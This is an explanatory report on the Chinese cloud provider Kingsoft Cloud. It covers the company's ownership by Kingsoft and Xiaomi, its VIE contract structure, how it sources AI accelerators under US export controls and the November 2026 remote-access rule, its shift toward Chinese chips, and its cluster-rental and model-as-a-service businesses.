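# Kingsoft Cloud and Chinese AI computing under US export controls

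## What is Kingsoft Cloud, and who controls it?

Kingsoft Cloud (金山云) is a Beijing company that rents out computing power. It began within Kingsoft, the Chinese software group behind the WPS Office suite. Its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and its 2025 revenue was 9.56 billion yuan, or about $1.37 billion.

A cloud provider buys or leases servers, installs them in data centres and rents out computing and storage over a network. Kingsoft Cloud sells both public and enterprise cloud services. Public cloud customers share the company's infrastructure and generally pay by the month for what they use. Enterprise cloud customers, such as hospitals, banks and public bodies, pay by the project for systems the company builds for them, often on their own premises. According to Kingsoft Cloud's *2025 Annual Report*, public cloud brought in 69% of revenue that year and enterprise cloud the rest.

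The growth now comes from AI computing, which needs different hardware. AI models rely largely on simple arithmetic that can be done in parallel, and AI accelerators are chips built to do it. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind. Customers use accelerators for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by processing very large amounts of data. Training a big model can occupy many linked accelerators for weeks. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Each request takes little computing, but requests keep coming for as long as people use the model.

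Kingsoft Cloud measures this business by AI cloud gross billings. 凤凰网财经's *金山云收入创5年最快增速，九个月负债多了142亿元，利息把利润吃掉了* (2026), from the finance desk of the Chinese news site ifeng, explains these as the amounts invoiced to customers, which differ slightly from revenue. Accounting rules determine how much revenue a company records and when, so revenue may not match invoices. In the third quarter of 2026, AI billings were 1.68 billion yuan, or 61% of public cloud revenue, up from 45% a year earlier. The percentage is approximate because it divides billings by revenue, but AI would still make up at least half of the public cloud business unless billings exceeded the matching revenue by more than a fifth.

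### From moving files to running models

The Kingsoft group set up Kingsoft Cloud's holding company in the Cayman Islands in January 2012 and an operating company in Beijing that April. Kingsoft Cloud's *Form 20-F*, its annual report for 2025 filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the business in its early years as a subsidiary controlled by Kingsoft Corporation, the group's listed parent. Kingsoft Cloud's revenue rose from 1.24 billion yuan in 2017 to 3.96 billion in 2019, when it lost 1.11 billion.

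Online video was one of Kingsoft Cloud's early markets, and video companies need content delivery (CDN), which sends video and web files to users from servers close to them. CDN is hard to make money from because the provider has to buy bandwidth from telecommunications operators, and CDN prices in China fell by 40 to 60% between 2018 and 2022. In 2021, Kingsoft Cloud's revenue reached 9.06 billion yuan, but its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was only 3.9%. Bandwidth and rack space alone used up 56% of revenue.

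Kingsoft Cloud's *2022 Annual Report* attributes a 13.0% fall in public cloud revenue that year, from 6.16 to 5.36 billion yuan, mainly to a "proactive scale-down" of its content delivery network (CDN) services. Data-centre costs, which include bandwidth and rack space, fell by 16.2%. Both figures cover a wider business, so they show the retreat from CDN only indirectly. "Proactive" is management's word, and some of that revenue might have been lost anyway, since prices had been falling for years. The effect on margins is clearer. Public cloud revenue fell again in 2023, to 4.38 billion yuan, but by 2024 data-centre costs were 43% below their 2021 level and the gross margin had reached 17.2%.

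Equipment makes up a larger share of costs in the business that replaced CDN. Depreciation and amortisation, mostly the yearly write-down of servers and other equipment, rose from 9% of the cost of revenue in 2021 to 29% in 2025. The number of servers fell from about 110,000 at the end of 2022 to about 101,500 at the end of 2025. This suggests that the servers are now much more expensive, and the company attributes the larger write-down mainly to new servers for AI. Total revenue passed its 2021 peak only in 2025.

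Kingsoft Cloud's enterprise business includes Camelot, a company that builds software and runs IT projects for banks and other clients. Kingsoft Cloud bought control of it in September 2021. By headcount, the group looks more like an IT contractor than an AI company. At the end of 2025, 12,947 of its 15,225 employees worked in solution development and services, and 1,120 worked in research and development.

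Wang Yulin, who had led the company through its Nasdaq listing, left as chief executive in 2022, the year of the CDN retreat. Zou Tao, already vice chairman of the board, took over as acting chief executive. It is hard to tell how much of the retreat was Zou's decision, since the annual figures cover both tenures. 凤凰网财经 still called him acting chief executive in November 2026.

### Two listings and an audit dispute

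Kingsoft Cloud went public on Nasdaq in May 2020. In its prospectus, it offered 30 million American depositary shares, each representing 15 ordinary shares, at $17 each, or $510 million in total before the underwriters exercised their option to buy more. Two existing shareholders bought shares at the same price as other investors. Kingsoft took 3.9% of the offering and Xiaomi, the maker of phones, appliances and electric cars, took 7.9%.

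Later that year the US Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which put the new listing at risk. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US regulator, inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but in China it needed the approval of Chinese authorities and for years could not carry out inspections. The Act now requires US trading in a company's securities to stop if the board cannot fully inspect the company's auditor for two consecutive years. On 16 December 2021 the board determined that it could not inspect firms based in mainland China and Hong Kong, including Kingsoft Cloud's auditor.

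The company added a Hong Kong listing in December 2022. The listing was "by way of introduction", meaning that existing shares were admitted to trading without new ones being sold, so it raised no money. It gave investors a second market where they could still trade the underlying ordinary shares if the United States closed Nasdaq to the company. That risk receded the same month. On 15 December the oversight board announced that it had gained full access to the Chinese and Hong Kong firms, and it withdrew its earlier finding.

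The threat is therefore not active now, but the law remains in force. Every year the board must decide whether it has full access, and Kingsoft Cloud acknowledges that this depends partly on the positions Chinese authorities take. If the board finds that it lacks full access two years in a row, the trading ban would return. The company also cites reports that the US administration may consider other limits on trading in Chinese securities. Both listings remain in place for now, and Kingsoft Cloud (2026) gave both ticker symbols in its results release of 24 November.

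### Who holds the votes

Kingsoft Corporation owned 33.2% of Kingsoft Cloud's shares and Xiaomi owned 10.4% at 31 March 2026, according to the ownership table in the Form 20-F. The risk factors in the same document give 32.9% and 10.3% for that date, but the share counts in the table match the higher figures. Every share carries the same vote, so the two companies together hold 43.6% of the votes. That is less than a majority, but if they vote the same way, they can carry any ordinary resolution, including one to remove a director, when fewer than about 87% of the shares vote.

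Lei Jun links the two groups. He ran Kingsoft before co-founding Xiaomi, which he leads as chairman and chief executive, and he became chairman of Kingsoft Corporation in 2011. He also chaired Kingsoft Cloud until 25 March 2026, when he resigned from its board. Zou signed Kingsoft Cloud's *Unaudited Financial Results* (2026), published that day, as chairman and acting chief executive. A few footnotes in the Form 20-F still describe Lei as chairman, apparently because the wording was left over from an earlier year.

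Xiaomi managers still sit on the board after Lei's departure. Qu Heng, a vice president of Xiaomi who chairs Xiaomi's technology committee, replaced Lei on the board and on the board's compensation and nomination committees. Another director, Zhang Duo, heads Xiaomi's AI platform department. Zou, Kingsoft Cloud's chairman and chief executive, is also chief executive of Kingsoft Corporation, its largest shareholder. Kingsoft Cloud's chief financial officer, Li Yi, who does not sit on the board, is also acting chief financial officer of Kingsoft Corporation.

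The other three of the six directors are independent. Nasdaq normally expects a majority of independent directors, but it lets foreign companies follow the practice of their home jurisdiction, and Kingsoft Cloud uses that exemption. The three independent directors form an audit committee that reviews dealings with Kingsoft and Xiaomi. These are substantial, since Xiaomi is a large customer and a lender.

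Kingsoft Corporation nevertheless accounts for Kingsoft Cloud as an associate. Kingsoft Cloud was a subsidiary until it listed on Nasdaq in 2020. A parent company controls its subsidiary and includes all of the subsidiary's revenue, costs and debts in its own accounts. An investor has significant influence over an associate but does not control it, so the investor records only its share of the associate's profit or loss.

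Consolidating Kingsoft Cloud would now more than double Kingsoft Corporation's reported revenue and bring all of the cloud company's losses and borrowing into its accounts. 第一财经's *金山软件发布2026三季度财报* (2026), a brief from the business news service Yicai, gives Kingsoft Corporation's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as 2.44 billion yuan, all of it from office software, games and related business. Kingsoft Cloud, its associate, had revenue of 3.48 billion yuan. 财新网's *金山软件公布2026年第三季度业绩* (2026), Kingsoft Corporation publicity published as a sponsored text on the Caixin news site, counts cloud among the group's three core businesses but a few paragraphs later calls Kingsoft Cloud an associate.

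Whether the classification is right is a matter of judgement, given a one-third stake and a shared chief executive. Under international accounting rules, an investor can control a company with less than half of the votes, for instance where the other shareholders are many and scattered. Kingsoft Cloud's own wording is slightly inconsistent, as it warns that disputes with the two groups may end on terms "less favorable to us than if we were dealing with a non-controlling shareholder", which suggests that they do have control. The most defensible description is that Kingsoft Corporation has the most influence over the company, followed by Xiaomi, and that neither has a formal majority.

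### The contracts under the shares

Shareholders of Kingsoft Cloud, including Kingsoft Corporation and Xiaomi, own stock in a listed Cayman Islands company that has no operations. Most of the business is run by variable interest entities (VIEs), Chinese companies that the Cayman company controls through contracts rather than by owning their shares. These entities produced 69% of revenue in 2025, up from 65% in 2023.

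The reason is that Chinese law limits foreign ownership of telecommunications companies. Running data-centre, content-delivery and internet-access services requires a licence for value-added telecommunications. Foreign investors may generally own no more than half of a company in the parts of that sector that China agreed to open when it joined the World Trade Organization, and none of a company in the other parts. A Cayman company counts as foreign even when its main shareholders are Chinese groups.

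The structure works as follows. Through a Hong Kong subsidiary the Cayman company owns two mainland companies, Beijing Kingsoft Cloud and Yunxiang Zhisheng, which Chinese law treats as foreign-invested. Alongside them stand the two VIEs, Zhuhai Kingsoft Cloud and Kingsoft Cloud Information, which hold the key licences and have Chinese owners on the register:

| VIE | Registered owners |
|---|---|
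| Zhuhai Kingsoft Cloud | Beijing Kingsoft Digital Entertainment, 79.6%; Qiu Weiqin, 20.4% |
| Kingsoft Cloud Information | Qiu Weiqin, 80%; Zou Tao, 20% |

Qiu is a family member of a director of Kingsoft Corporation. Qiu ultimately owns 80% of Beijing Kingsoft Digital Entertainment, and Lei Peili, a family member of Lei Jun, owns the other 20%. Qiu holds about 84% of Zhuhai Kingsoft Cloud, directly and through that company. Zou's stake belonged to Wang Yulin until 2022. On 24 August that year, the parties terminated Wang's contracts and signed new ones with Zou.

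A set of contracts then strips these owners of nearly everything that ownership usually brings:

- Under a service agreement each VIE pays its foreign-invested counterpart fees equal to all of its revenue after agreed costs. For Zhuhai Kingsoft Cloud the agreement runs for 20 years from November 2012, and the counterpart alone can renew it.
- A voting trust hands the owners' votes to a person whom the counterpart chooses.
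- A purchase option lets the counterpart buy the shares, when the law allows, for a nominal sum, the amount of an earlier loan or the legal minimum, depending on the owner.
- The owners pledge their shares as security, and the individual owners' spouses sign away any claim to them.

In return, the listed company promises the VIEs unlimited financial support, which is why US accounting rules let it report their results as its own. In 2025 the VIEs paid the group's mainland subsidiaries 33.1 million yuan for services, about half a percent of the VIEs' revenue, while the rest of the group lent them 2.64 billion yuan. The service payments were most likely small because the VIEs had little profit to pay out.

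Regulators could decide that the contracts evade the ownership limits, and then revoke licences, impose fines or order the company to restructure. China's Foreign Investment Law, in force since 2020, leaves unclear whether control by contract counts as foreign investment. A 2015 draft would have counted it when the ultimate controller was foreign. The registered owners could also refuse to honour the contracts. The company would then have to go to arbitration in China and, if it won and the owners still refused, ask a Chinese court to enforce the award. Kingsoft Cloud reports that, to its knowledge, no Chinese court has tested its contracts, and that it has no arrangements for handling conflicts of interest with the registered owners. Its Chinese lawyers, Fangda Partners, consider the contracts valid and enforceable under current law, with the usual warning that the authorities may interpret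 that law differently in future.

These owners seem unlikely to quarrel openly with the company while Kingsoft and the Lei family remain on good terms with it. But the arrangement is also a form of control, because an outside investor who bought most of the shares would still depend on relatives of people at Kingsoft, and on Zou, to honour the contracts.

The legal reason for the VIE structure may be weakening. In April 2024 China's industry ministry announced pilot zones in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hainan where foreign investors may own all of a data-centre or content-delivery business. Kingsoft Cloud says it may have to adjust its contracts as the rules develop, but does not commit to replacing them with ownership. Zhuhai, where one of the two VIEs originated and got its name, is not among the pilot zones.

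### How independent is it?

In its 2020 prospectus, Kingsoft Cloud called itself the largest independent cloud provider in China, citing Frost & Sullivan, a research firm it had commissioned. Its Form 20-F defines independent providers as those that do not belong to large conglomerates whose many businesses could compete with their customers. The company's sales argument is that customers can avoid handing their data to a rival, as they might if they used a cloud such as Alibaba's or Tencent's. In its 2022 annual report, Kingsoft Cloud extended this argument to AI, saying that independent model developers would prefer a neutral supplier because the big internet groups were building their own language models.

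The "neutral cloud" label has some basis. Kingsoft Cloud is not a division of an internet group. It has its own listing and outside shareholders, and cloud services are its main business. But the definition depends on the word "belong", and a customer worried about conflicts of interest would probably also ask whether its competitors have ties to Kingsoft Cloud. Caixin (财新网) reports that the "neutral cloud" position has helped to win customers including games companies, autonomous driving companies and AI laboratories. Kingsoft Corporation makes games, and Xiaomi sells electric cars and has its own AI department, whose head sits on Kingsoft Cloud's board. Kingsoft Cloud also works from a building in Xiaomi's science park in Beijing and licenses its name from Kingsoft. It acknowledges in its risk factors that these relationships may limit its ability to do business with competitors of the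 two groups.

Kingsoft Cloud is therefore "independent" only in the company's narrow sense of being independent from China's largest internet groups. A games studio that competes with Kingsoft, or a carmaker that competes with Xiaomi, has much the same reason to be cautious about using Kingsoft Cloud as about using Tencent or Alibaba. None of this is evidence that Xiaomi or Kingsoft has ever seen a rival's data or turned a customer away.

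## How does Kingsoft Cloud obtain AI chips under US export controls?

Kingsoft Cloud gets its AI accelerators mainly by buying and leasing servers from suppliers in China. Its 2025 Form 20-F describes the accelerators only as GPUs and gives no makers, models or quantities, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its computing depends on American chips. The rules that limit its choices are public, and its managers have described how they handle shortages.

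### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Its authority covers many chips made outside the United States with American technology, including Nvidia accelerators made in Taiwan.

The main test is a score called total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can carry out per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. The newer H100 scores about 15,800. BIS has changed the tests several times, and Nvidia has responded with chips designed to pass them:

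| Date | US rule or decision | Effect on Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence for chips that score at least 4,800 and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more | A100 and H100 restricted; Nvidia offers the A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Link speed no longer counts; lower limits for chips with high performance for their size | A800 and H800 restricted; Nvidia offers the much slower H20 |
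| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 | Sales stop until the government agrees that summer to grant licences |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000, if their memory bandwidth is also below a limit | Nvidia can seek licences for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory |

The first rule allowed the H800, which could do almost as much arithmetic as the H100 but had slower links, a drawback mainly for customers who joined many chips together. The 2023 rule restricted the H800 too by basing its limits on arithmetic alone. The H20 scores about 2,370, just under one of the new limits, but has more memory than the original H100. Its score understates its usefulness for inference, which often has to wait for data from memory.

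A separate plan for worldwide licensing, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, never took effect in practice. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security formally withdrew it and restated the requirement that matters most to Kingsoft Cloud. Anyone who exports advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, needs a licence, as does anyone who transfers such chips to that company within another country. Kingsoft Cloud is registered in the Cayman Islands, but the requirement still applies because its head office is in Beijing.

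Chinese authorities have also created barriers to buying US AI chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. In November 2025, Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data-centre projects to use only Chinese AI chips. A US licence may therefore not be enough to complete a sale, particularly when Kingsoft Cloud is building a system for a public body.

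### What the Form 20-F discloses

Kingsoft Cloud tells investors that US controls on advanced semiconductors "may limit our ability to source necessary hardware". It says it cannot promise to obtain enough GPUs "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", because of export restrictions, global shortages, demand from other industries and geopolitics. It also warns that future controls could prevent it from obtaining semiconductors directly or indirectly, and that the US or Chinese government could force companies from the two countries to end their agreements.

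Beyond these warnings about what might happen, managers have said on results calls that shortages were already holding back sales. Liu Tao, a senior vice president, said in Kingsoft Cloud's *KC Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the resources available had restricted its business of selling pay-per-use access to AI models, and that meeting a long backlog of demand depended mainly on supply. Export controls probably contributed to the shortages, but they were not necessarily the main cause. Zou Tao, the chief executive, said on the same call that prices were rising for everything from components to complete servers, as they would in any shortage.

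In its Form 20-F, Kingsoft Cloud says that its general-purpose cloud servers support Intel's sixth-generation Xeon and AMD's Turin processors, but it does not name the brand of GPU in its AI servers. It also does not say how many of its servers contain accelerators, and it identifies its suppliers only as data-centre operators, telecommunications operators and server providers in China.

Kingsoft Cloud offers hundreds of servers for training large models, connected by InfiniBand or RoCE, two kinds of fast network. Nvidia is the main supplier of InfiniBand equipment, so this is consistent with the company using Nvidia accelerators. It does not prove that, because RoCE runs on Ethernet equipment from many manufacturers and works with other chips.

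Kingsoft Cloud does not appear to be on the US Entity List, which extends licence requirements to a much wider range of American goods for the organisations it names. In its risk factor on sanctions and export controls, the company discusses the list as a restriction on other Chinese companies and describes how it could itself be harmed through effects on its industry. A company on the list would be expected to say so there. Kingsoft Cloud also mentions no designation there by the Pentagon, which keeps a separate list of companies it considers linked to China's military. The Pentagon put Xiaomi on an earlier version of that list in January 2021 but removed it in May, after Xiaomi won a court injunction.

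Kingsoft Cloud is not on the Entity List, but the controls on advanced accelerators still apply to it because they depend on where a company has its headquarters. The main benefit of staying off the list is probably continued access to less sensitive goods, including the Intel and AMD processors in its ordinary servers.

### Buying, leasing and old stock

Kingsoft Cloud gave its most direct account of how it finds chips on its August 2026 results call. According to Benzinga's *Kingsoft Cloud Hldgs Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), an automated transcript of the interpreter's English, an analyst asked how chip procurement had gone since June. Tian Kaiyan, a senior vice president, replied that the market had been hearing about limited supply since 2023 and that this was "a new norm". He said Kingsoft Cloud was responding by working with more partners and suppliers and making its systems compatible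 with more Chinese chips. He did not name any chip models or companies. He also argued that the constraints had not greatly held back China's AI industry, which is harder to reconcile with the backlog Liu had described a quarter earlier.

Some of Kingsoft Cloud's accelerators may predate the controls. The rules restrict new transfers but do not generally require owners to give up chips they acquired lawfully, so older chips can stay in use for years. The company does not disclose the age of its accelerators, but its recent growth is too large to have come from equipment it already had. The book value of its property and equipment, which includes more than accelerators, rose from 4.63 billion yuan at the end of 2024 to 10.09 billion a year later. The VIEs and their subsidiaries hold nearly all of it, 9.95 billion yuan.

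Kingsoft Cloud buys some of its new equipment from server makers and other suppliers. The accelerators usually come already installed, so the company does not need to deal directly with the chip designer. The company says it ordinarily buys equipment order by order and generally has no long-term contracts guaranteeing supply. Tian said a few large purchases made up most of the spending, which therefore varied widely from month to month. Buying order by order lets the company take equipment when it becomes available, but it also means that losing one supplier or missing one large order could delay a whole group of customers.

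Kingsoft Cloud says that it leases servers as well as buying them, and its managers include leased equipment when they report how much the company has invested. Leasing lets the company use accelerators that someone else has obtained, so it may help with the shortage of chips as well as conserve cash. Kingsoft Cloud does not say who the lessors are or which chips they supply.

Leased chips may still be subject to the export rules. BIS requires licences for certain transfers within a country, so a Chinese company may need approval to move restricted hardware to another Chinese company. Whether a particular lease requires a licence would depend on the chip, its history and the lease terms. None of the documents discussed here alleges that Kingsoft Cloud obtained chips in breach of the controls, and leasing servers is not evidence that it did.

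The search for capacity has also changed Kingsoft Cloud's relations with competitors. On the first-quarter call, an analyst asked about AI companies turning to GPU rental firms and telecommunications operators instead of the large cloud providers. Zou answered that some former competitors had become partners since the second half of 2025. He pointed to cooperation between private and state-owned companies and said the gap between supply and demand had pushed them to combine their strengths. This fits what Tian later said about adding partners, but Zou did not identify any partner as a supplier of accelerators.

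### Moving to Chinese chips

Unlike Nvidia's chips, Chinese accelerators such as Huawei's Ascend do not need a US licence to be sold in China, but a cloud provider cannot simply swap one for the other.

Software is usually the first obstacle to replacing Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. Most AI programs rely at some level on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, while Huawei's Ascend chips use Huawei's own system, CANN. Tools such as PyTorch hide many of the differences, but engineers still have to replace Nvidia-specific code, tune the new code for speed and check that the model's answers are as good as before. They may have to repeat some of this work for each model and each kind of chip. According to Benzinga, Kingsoft Cloud's StarFlow platform offered 120 models by August 2026, so supporting all of them on several Chinese chips would take considerable work.

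Networking and memory are the other main difficulties, and both are more serious in training than in inference. In training, many accelerators work on the same model and exchange results at every step, so a slow link delays the whole group and one failed chip can interrupt the job. In inference, a single server or a small group can often hold a complete copy of the model, so the provider can add Chinese chips a few servers at a time and send requests to other copies if something goes wrong.

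Training a model takes much more memory than running it. The parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model take up 200 gigabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers. A common way of training the same model needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,600 gigabytes, because the system also has to store the correction for each parameter and a record of earlier corrections. Both tasks need further working memory. Small numerical differences between chips also matter more in training, since errors can build up over many steps.

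Tian made the same distinction in August when he described Chinese chips as particularly good for inference. This may help Kingsoft Cloud, since much of its growth in demand is in inference. But a chip that runs a finished model well cannot necessarily replace Nvidia's in a large training cluster.

Kingsoft Cloud's most specific statements about Chinese chips concern Galaxy Stack, software that lets customers run a version of the company's public cloud on their own premises. In August, management said Galaxy Stack had completed "deep integration" with several mainstream Chinese AI chips and could show administrators the chips' condition throughout their working life. Customers can therefore manage supported chips through the software. Management did not name the chips or say how many were in use.

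A quarter earlier, Kingsoft Cloud had announced a partnership with a "leading domestic chip manufacturer", again without naming it. The two companies were building a service covering everything from chips to applications, for customers who wanted high security and control. Management presented the service as part of the enterprise cloud business and said it was advancing large-scale commercial deployment, but gave no number of chips or customers. The announcement is therefore better evidence of a plan to sell such systems than of their scale.

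Neither announcement specifies which chips are in the servers that Kingsoft Cloud rents out from its own data centres. A hospital or state-owned company could run Galaxy Stack on Chinese chips while the public cloud continued to rely mostly on Nvidia. Tian's remarks suggest that the company's own purchasing also includes Chinese chips, because he was answering a question about procurement. The company has not disclosed what share they make up.

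Even a company willing to switch completely to Chinese chips could have trouble finding enough of them. US controls also cover equipment for making advanced semiconductors and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that accelerators need to receive data quickly. Chinese manufacturers therefore have to make advanced chips without some of the best foreign tools. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Kingsoft Cloud would have to compete for them with other Chinese cloud providers and AI companies.

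It has also become harder to have Chinese chip designs made abroad. BIS tells foreign chipmakers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre accelerator unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule gives designers based in China and other countries that face the licence requirement fewer ways to overcome that presumption. It could therefore limit the supply of Chinese accelerators as well as American ones.

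### Computing outside China

Chinese companies can also use accelerators without importing them, by connecting over a network to chips in data centres outside mainland China. This is called offshore compute. Because the chips do not move, controls on hardware for years left a gap in the control of access to computing power.

Kingsoft Cloud says that most of its servers are in China and "a small part" are elsewhere, but it does not specify the countries or the hardware in that passage. The company's definition of "China" excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so some of the servers it counts as abroad could be in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. The passage does not show that any of the servers abroad contain restricted accelerators, or that the company rents such accelerators from foreign data centres.

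If Kingsoft Cloud wanted advanced US accelerators for its own data centre in, say, Singapore, the existing rule would already require a licence because the company is headquartered in Beijing. The new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, extends the controls to data centres owned by others. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

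The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that computing becomes "significant" when the chips made available have a combined TPP above 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips between sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share work as a single system. A modest inference service could stay under the limit, but a training cluster of several hundred H100 servers would be well above it.

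The rule also applies when a data centre changes its use. An operator that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence before it provides computing above the threshold to Chinese companies. Operators already doing so when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue, or they may face restrictions on future exports. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, but this exception does not cover Kingsoft Cloud's business of training and running large AI models.

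At the same time, BIS added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters or parents are exempt if the required reports are filed. The requirement gives US officials more control over the supply of chips to several countries where a Chinese cloud company might look for foreign capacity, regardless of who the data centre's customers will be.

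Some details of the rule could still change. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expect questions about the threshold and how it combines linked sites. They also consider some statements by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements open to dispute. BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. This is unusual, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations remarked on it in Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

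The effect on Kingsoft Cloud depends on how much foreign computing it uses, which it did not disclose when describing its servers. If it relies almost entirely on equipment in mainland China, the remote-access requirement will change little for its existing services. The requirement would matter more if the company wanted to rent large clusters abroad to make up for shortages at home. Zou spoke about regulation only in general terms on the third-quarter call, five days after the rule took effect. According to ITBear's transcript, *金山云 Kingsoft Cloud Holdings Limited 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026), he opened by saying that technology, supply, demand and regulation now interact in more complex ways, but that short-term fluctuations do not change the industry's long-term potential.

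## What does the company sell from its AI compute, and to whom?

Kingsoft Cloud sells AI computing in two main ways. It rents whole clusters of servers, usually under long contracts, to companies that train or run their own models, and it hosts models that customers pay for by usage. Xiaomi and Kingsoft account for about a quarter of its revenue. Managers identify most of the other AI customers only by industry.

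### Data centres and the move west

Kingsoft Cloud owned two data centres at the end of 2025 and leased space in others for its roughly 101,500 servers. Data-centre costs were 3.11 billion yuan that year, about a third of revenue. Its 2025 environmental and social report gives energy figures for two sites, Yizhuang in Beijing and Yixianyuan in Tianjin. For every unit of electricity used by the computers, cooling and other overheads used another 0.36 units in Beijing and 0.26 in Tianjin. These may be the two data centres it owns, but ownership is not stated with the figures.

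Beijing and Tianjin are close to customers, but land and electricity are cheaper in western China. In 2022 the government launched a national programme called East Data West Computing to move some of the country's computing there. The programme designates eight hub regions for large data centres, half of them in the west, and improves the network links between the hubs and the eastern cities. A signal takes roughly five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. That delay could spoil a fast online game but makes little difference to a training job that runs for weeks.

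Gansu province is one of the western hubs, and its data centres cluster around the city of Qingyang. Zou Tao said on a quarterly results call in November 2025 that Kingsoft Cloud would build the city government's cloud platform, according to the transcript in Fintool's *Kingsoft Cloud Holdings* (2025). A Qingyang subsidiary of one of the company's VIEs received a telecommunications licence in January 2026. By August, Kingsoft Cloud had agreed with a company called Yunshang Gansu to build and run a cloud for public services across the province.

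Both Gansu projects provide computing for local government. Zou mentioned Qingyang's importance as a centre for AI computing, but the contract he announced was for digital public services. The projects give the company a presence in a western hub, but they are not evidence that it trains AI models there for customers elsewhere.

### From a rented cluster to a software agent

A robotics company training a model to turn camera images into movements could start by renting "bare metal" servers, which are physical machines it does not share with other customers. Kingsoft Cloud says in its Form 20-F that it can deliver a standard bare metal server in as little as 30 minutes. A large cluster would presumably take longer, particularly when accelerators are scarce.

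The robotics company also needs to store its data. It can keep years of video in cheap bulk storage and copy the part it is using to a faster file system that many servers can read at once. Speed matters because an accelerator costs as much when it is waiting for data as when it is working. Storage is still a small part of an AI project's cost, according to the company's managers.

Kingsoft Cloud also sells software to manage training. Its StarFlow platform queues jobs, divides accelerators between teams, and monitors each task. It also has tools to recover automatically from accelerator faults, so engineers don't have to find the broken machine and restart the job themselves. In the second quarter of 2026, the company made it easier for training jobs to share machines. Customers who rent bare metal can run their own management software instead, and a large AI laboratory may well prefer to.

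Once the model is ready, the robotics company can run it on rented accelerators or use a model that Kingsoft Cloud already hosts. The second option is called model as a service (MaaS). The company's programs send requests over the internet and receive answers, and Kingsoft Cloud manages the servers. Kingsoft Cloud launched the current version of the service, which it calls the model API, in the third quarter of 2025.

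AgentKit, which followed in the second quarter of 2026, is for building software agents. An agent uses a model to choose its next step, then carries it out through other programs, for instance by searching a database or running code. The robotics company might build one that reads fault reports, looks up the repair manual and drafts an order for parts. AgentKit provides an isolated space where the agent can run code without endangering other systems. It also stores information the agent needs to keep between tasks and provides tools for testing how well the agent works.

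The name StarFlow originally covered all of these services. In the third quarter of 2026, Kingsoft Cloud split them into three products, according to Kingsoft Corporation's publicity on Caixin (财新网). The training platform became Xinghong (星泓), the hosted models kept the name StarFlow (星流), and AgentKit became Xingyuan (星源).

### Who pays for an idle machine?

A customer who rents a cluster pays for it whether or not they use it. Liu Tao said on the August 2026 call that utilisation is therefore "by nature 100%" from Kingsoft Cloud's point of view, that long contracts keep it there, and that the business is relatively safe.

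This makes revenue fairly predictable, but it rises in steps as the company delivers clusters. On the November 2025 call, Zou said some clusters had been only partly ready in the second quarter of that year, so customers paid for only part of them. By the third quarter the company had delivered them in full and could bill for all of them. Zou said this was the main reason AI revenue grew that quarter.

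Kingsoft Cloud still bears some risk. It generally gives customers 30 to 180 days to pay, so a customer that runs out of money could leave it with an unpaid bill and a cluster to rent out again. Newer accelerators may also have made the old ones less attractive by the time a contract ends. The risk depends a good deal on the length of the contracts, which Liu did not give.

With MaaS, Kingsoft Cloud bears the cost of idle machines because customers generally pay by the token, a piece of text that is often a word or part of one. A server's income is the price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens the server can produce when fully busy and the share of the time it is busy. If the price halves, the server must produce twice as many tokens to earn the same income. If it is already busy 60% of the time, extra demand can raise its output by at most two thirds, so the company would also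 have to make the model run faster.

Liu named token prices, the arrival of new models and operating efficiency as the main uncertainties in MaaS. When a new model arrives, customers may leave the old one quickly, and the company then has to move its servers to the replacement and tune them again. Li Yi, the chief financial officer, nevertheless described MaaS as the more profitable business overall, without giving separate figures. The two businesses compete for the same scarce accelerators, and Liu said the company keeps reviewing how to divide them.

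According to Benzinga's transcript, MaaS revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than 12 times that of the first quarter, but management did not disclose either amount. If first-quarter revenue was 5 million yuan, it would have grown to 60 million, about 2% of the company's revenue; if it was 50 million, it would have grown to 600 million, nearly half of all AI billings. Both fit management's statement, so the growth rate is almost no guide to the size of the business. The computing shortage that Liu described in the first quarter may also have made the starting point unusually low.

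Kingsoft Corporation described the third quarter more cautiously, calling the scale of the MaaS business "steady" (稳健), a word that Chinese companies use for anything from flat sales to healthy growth. It would probably have chosen a stronger word if the business had grown twelvefold again.

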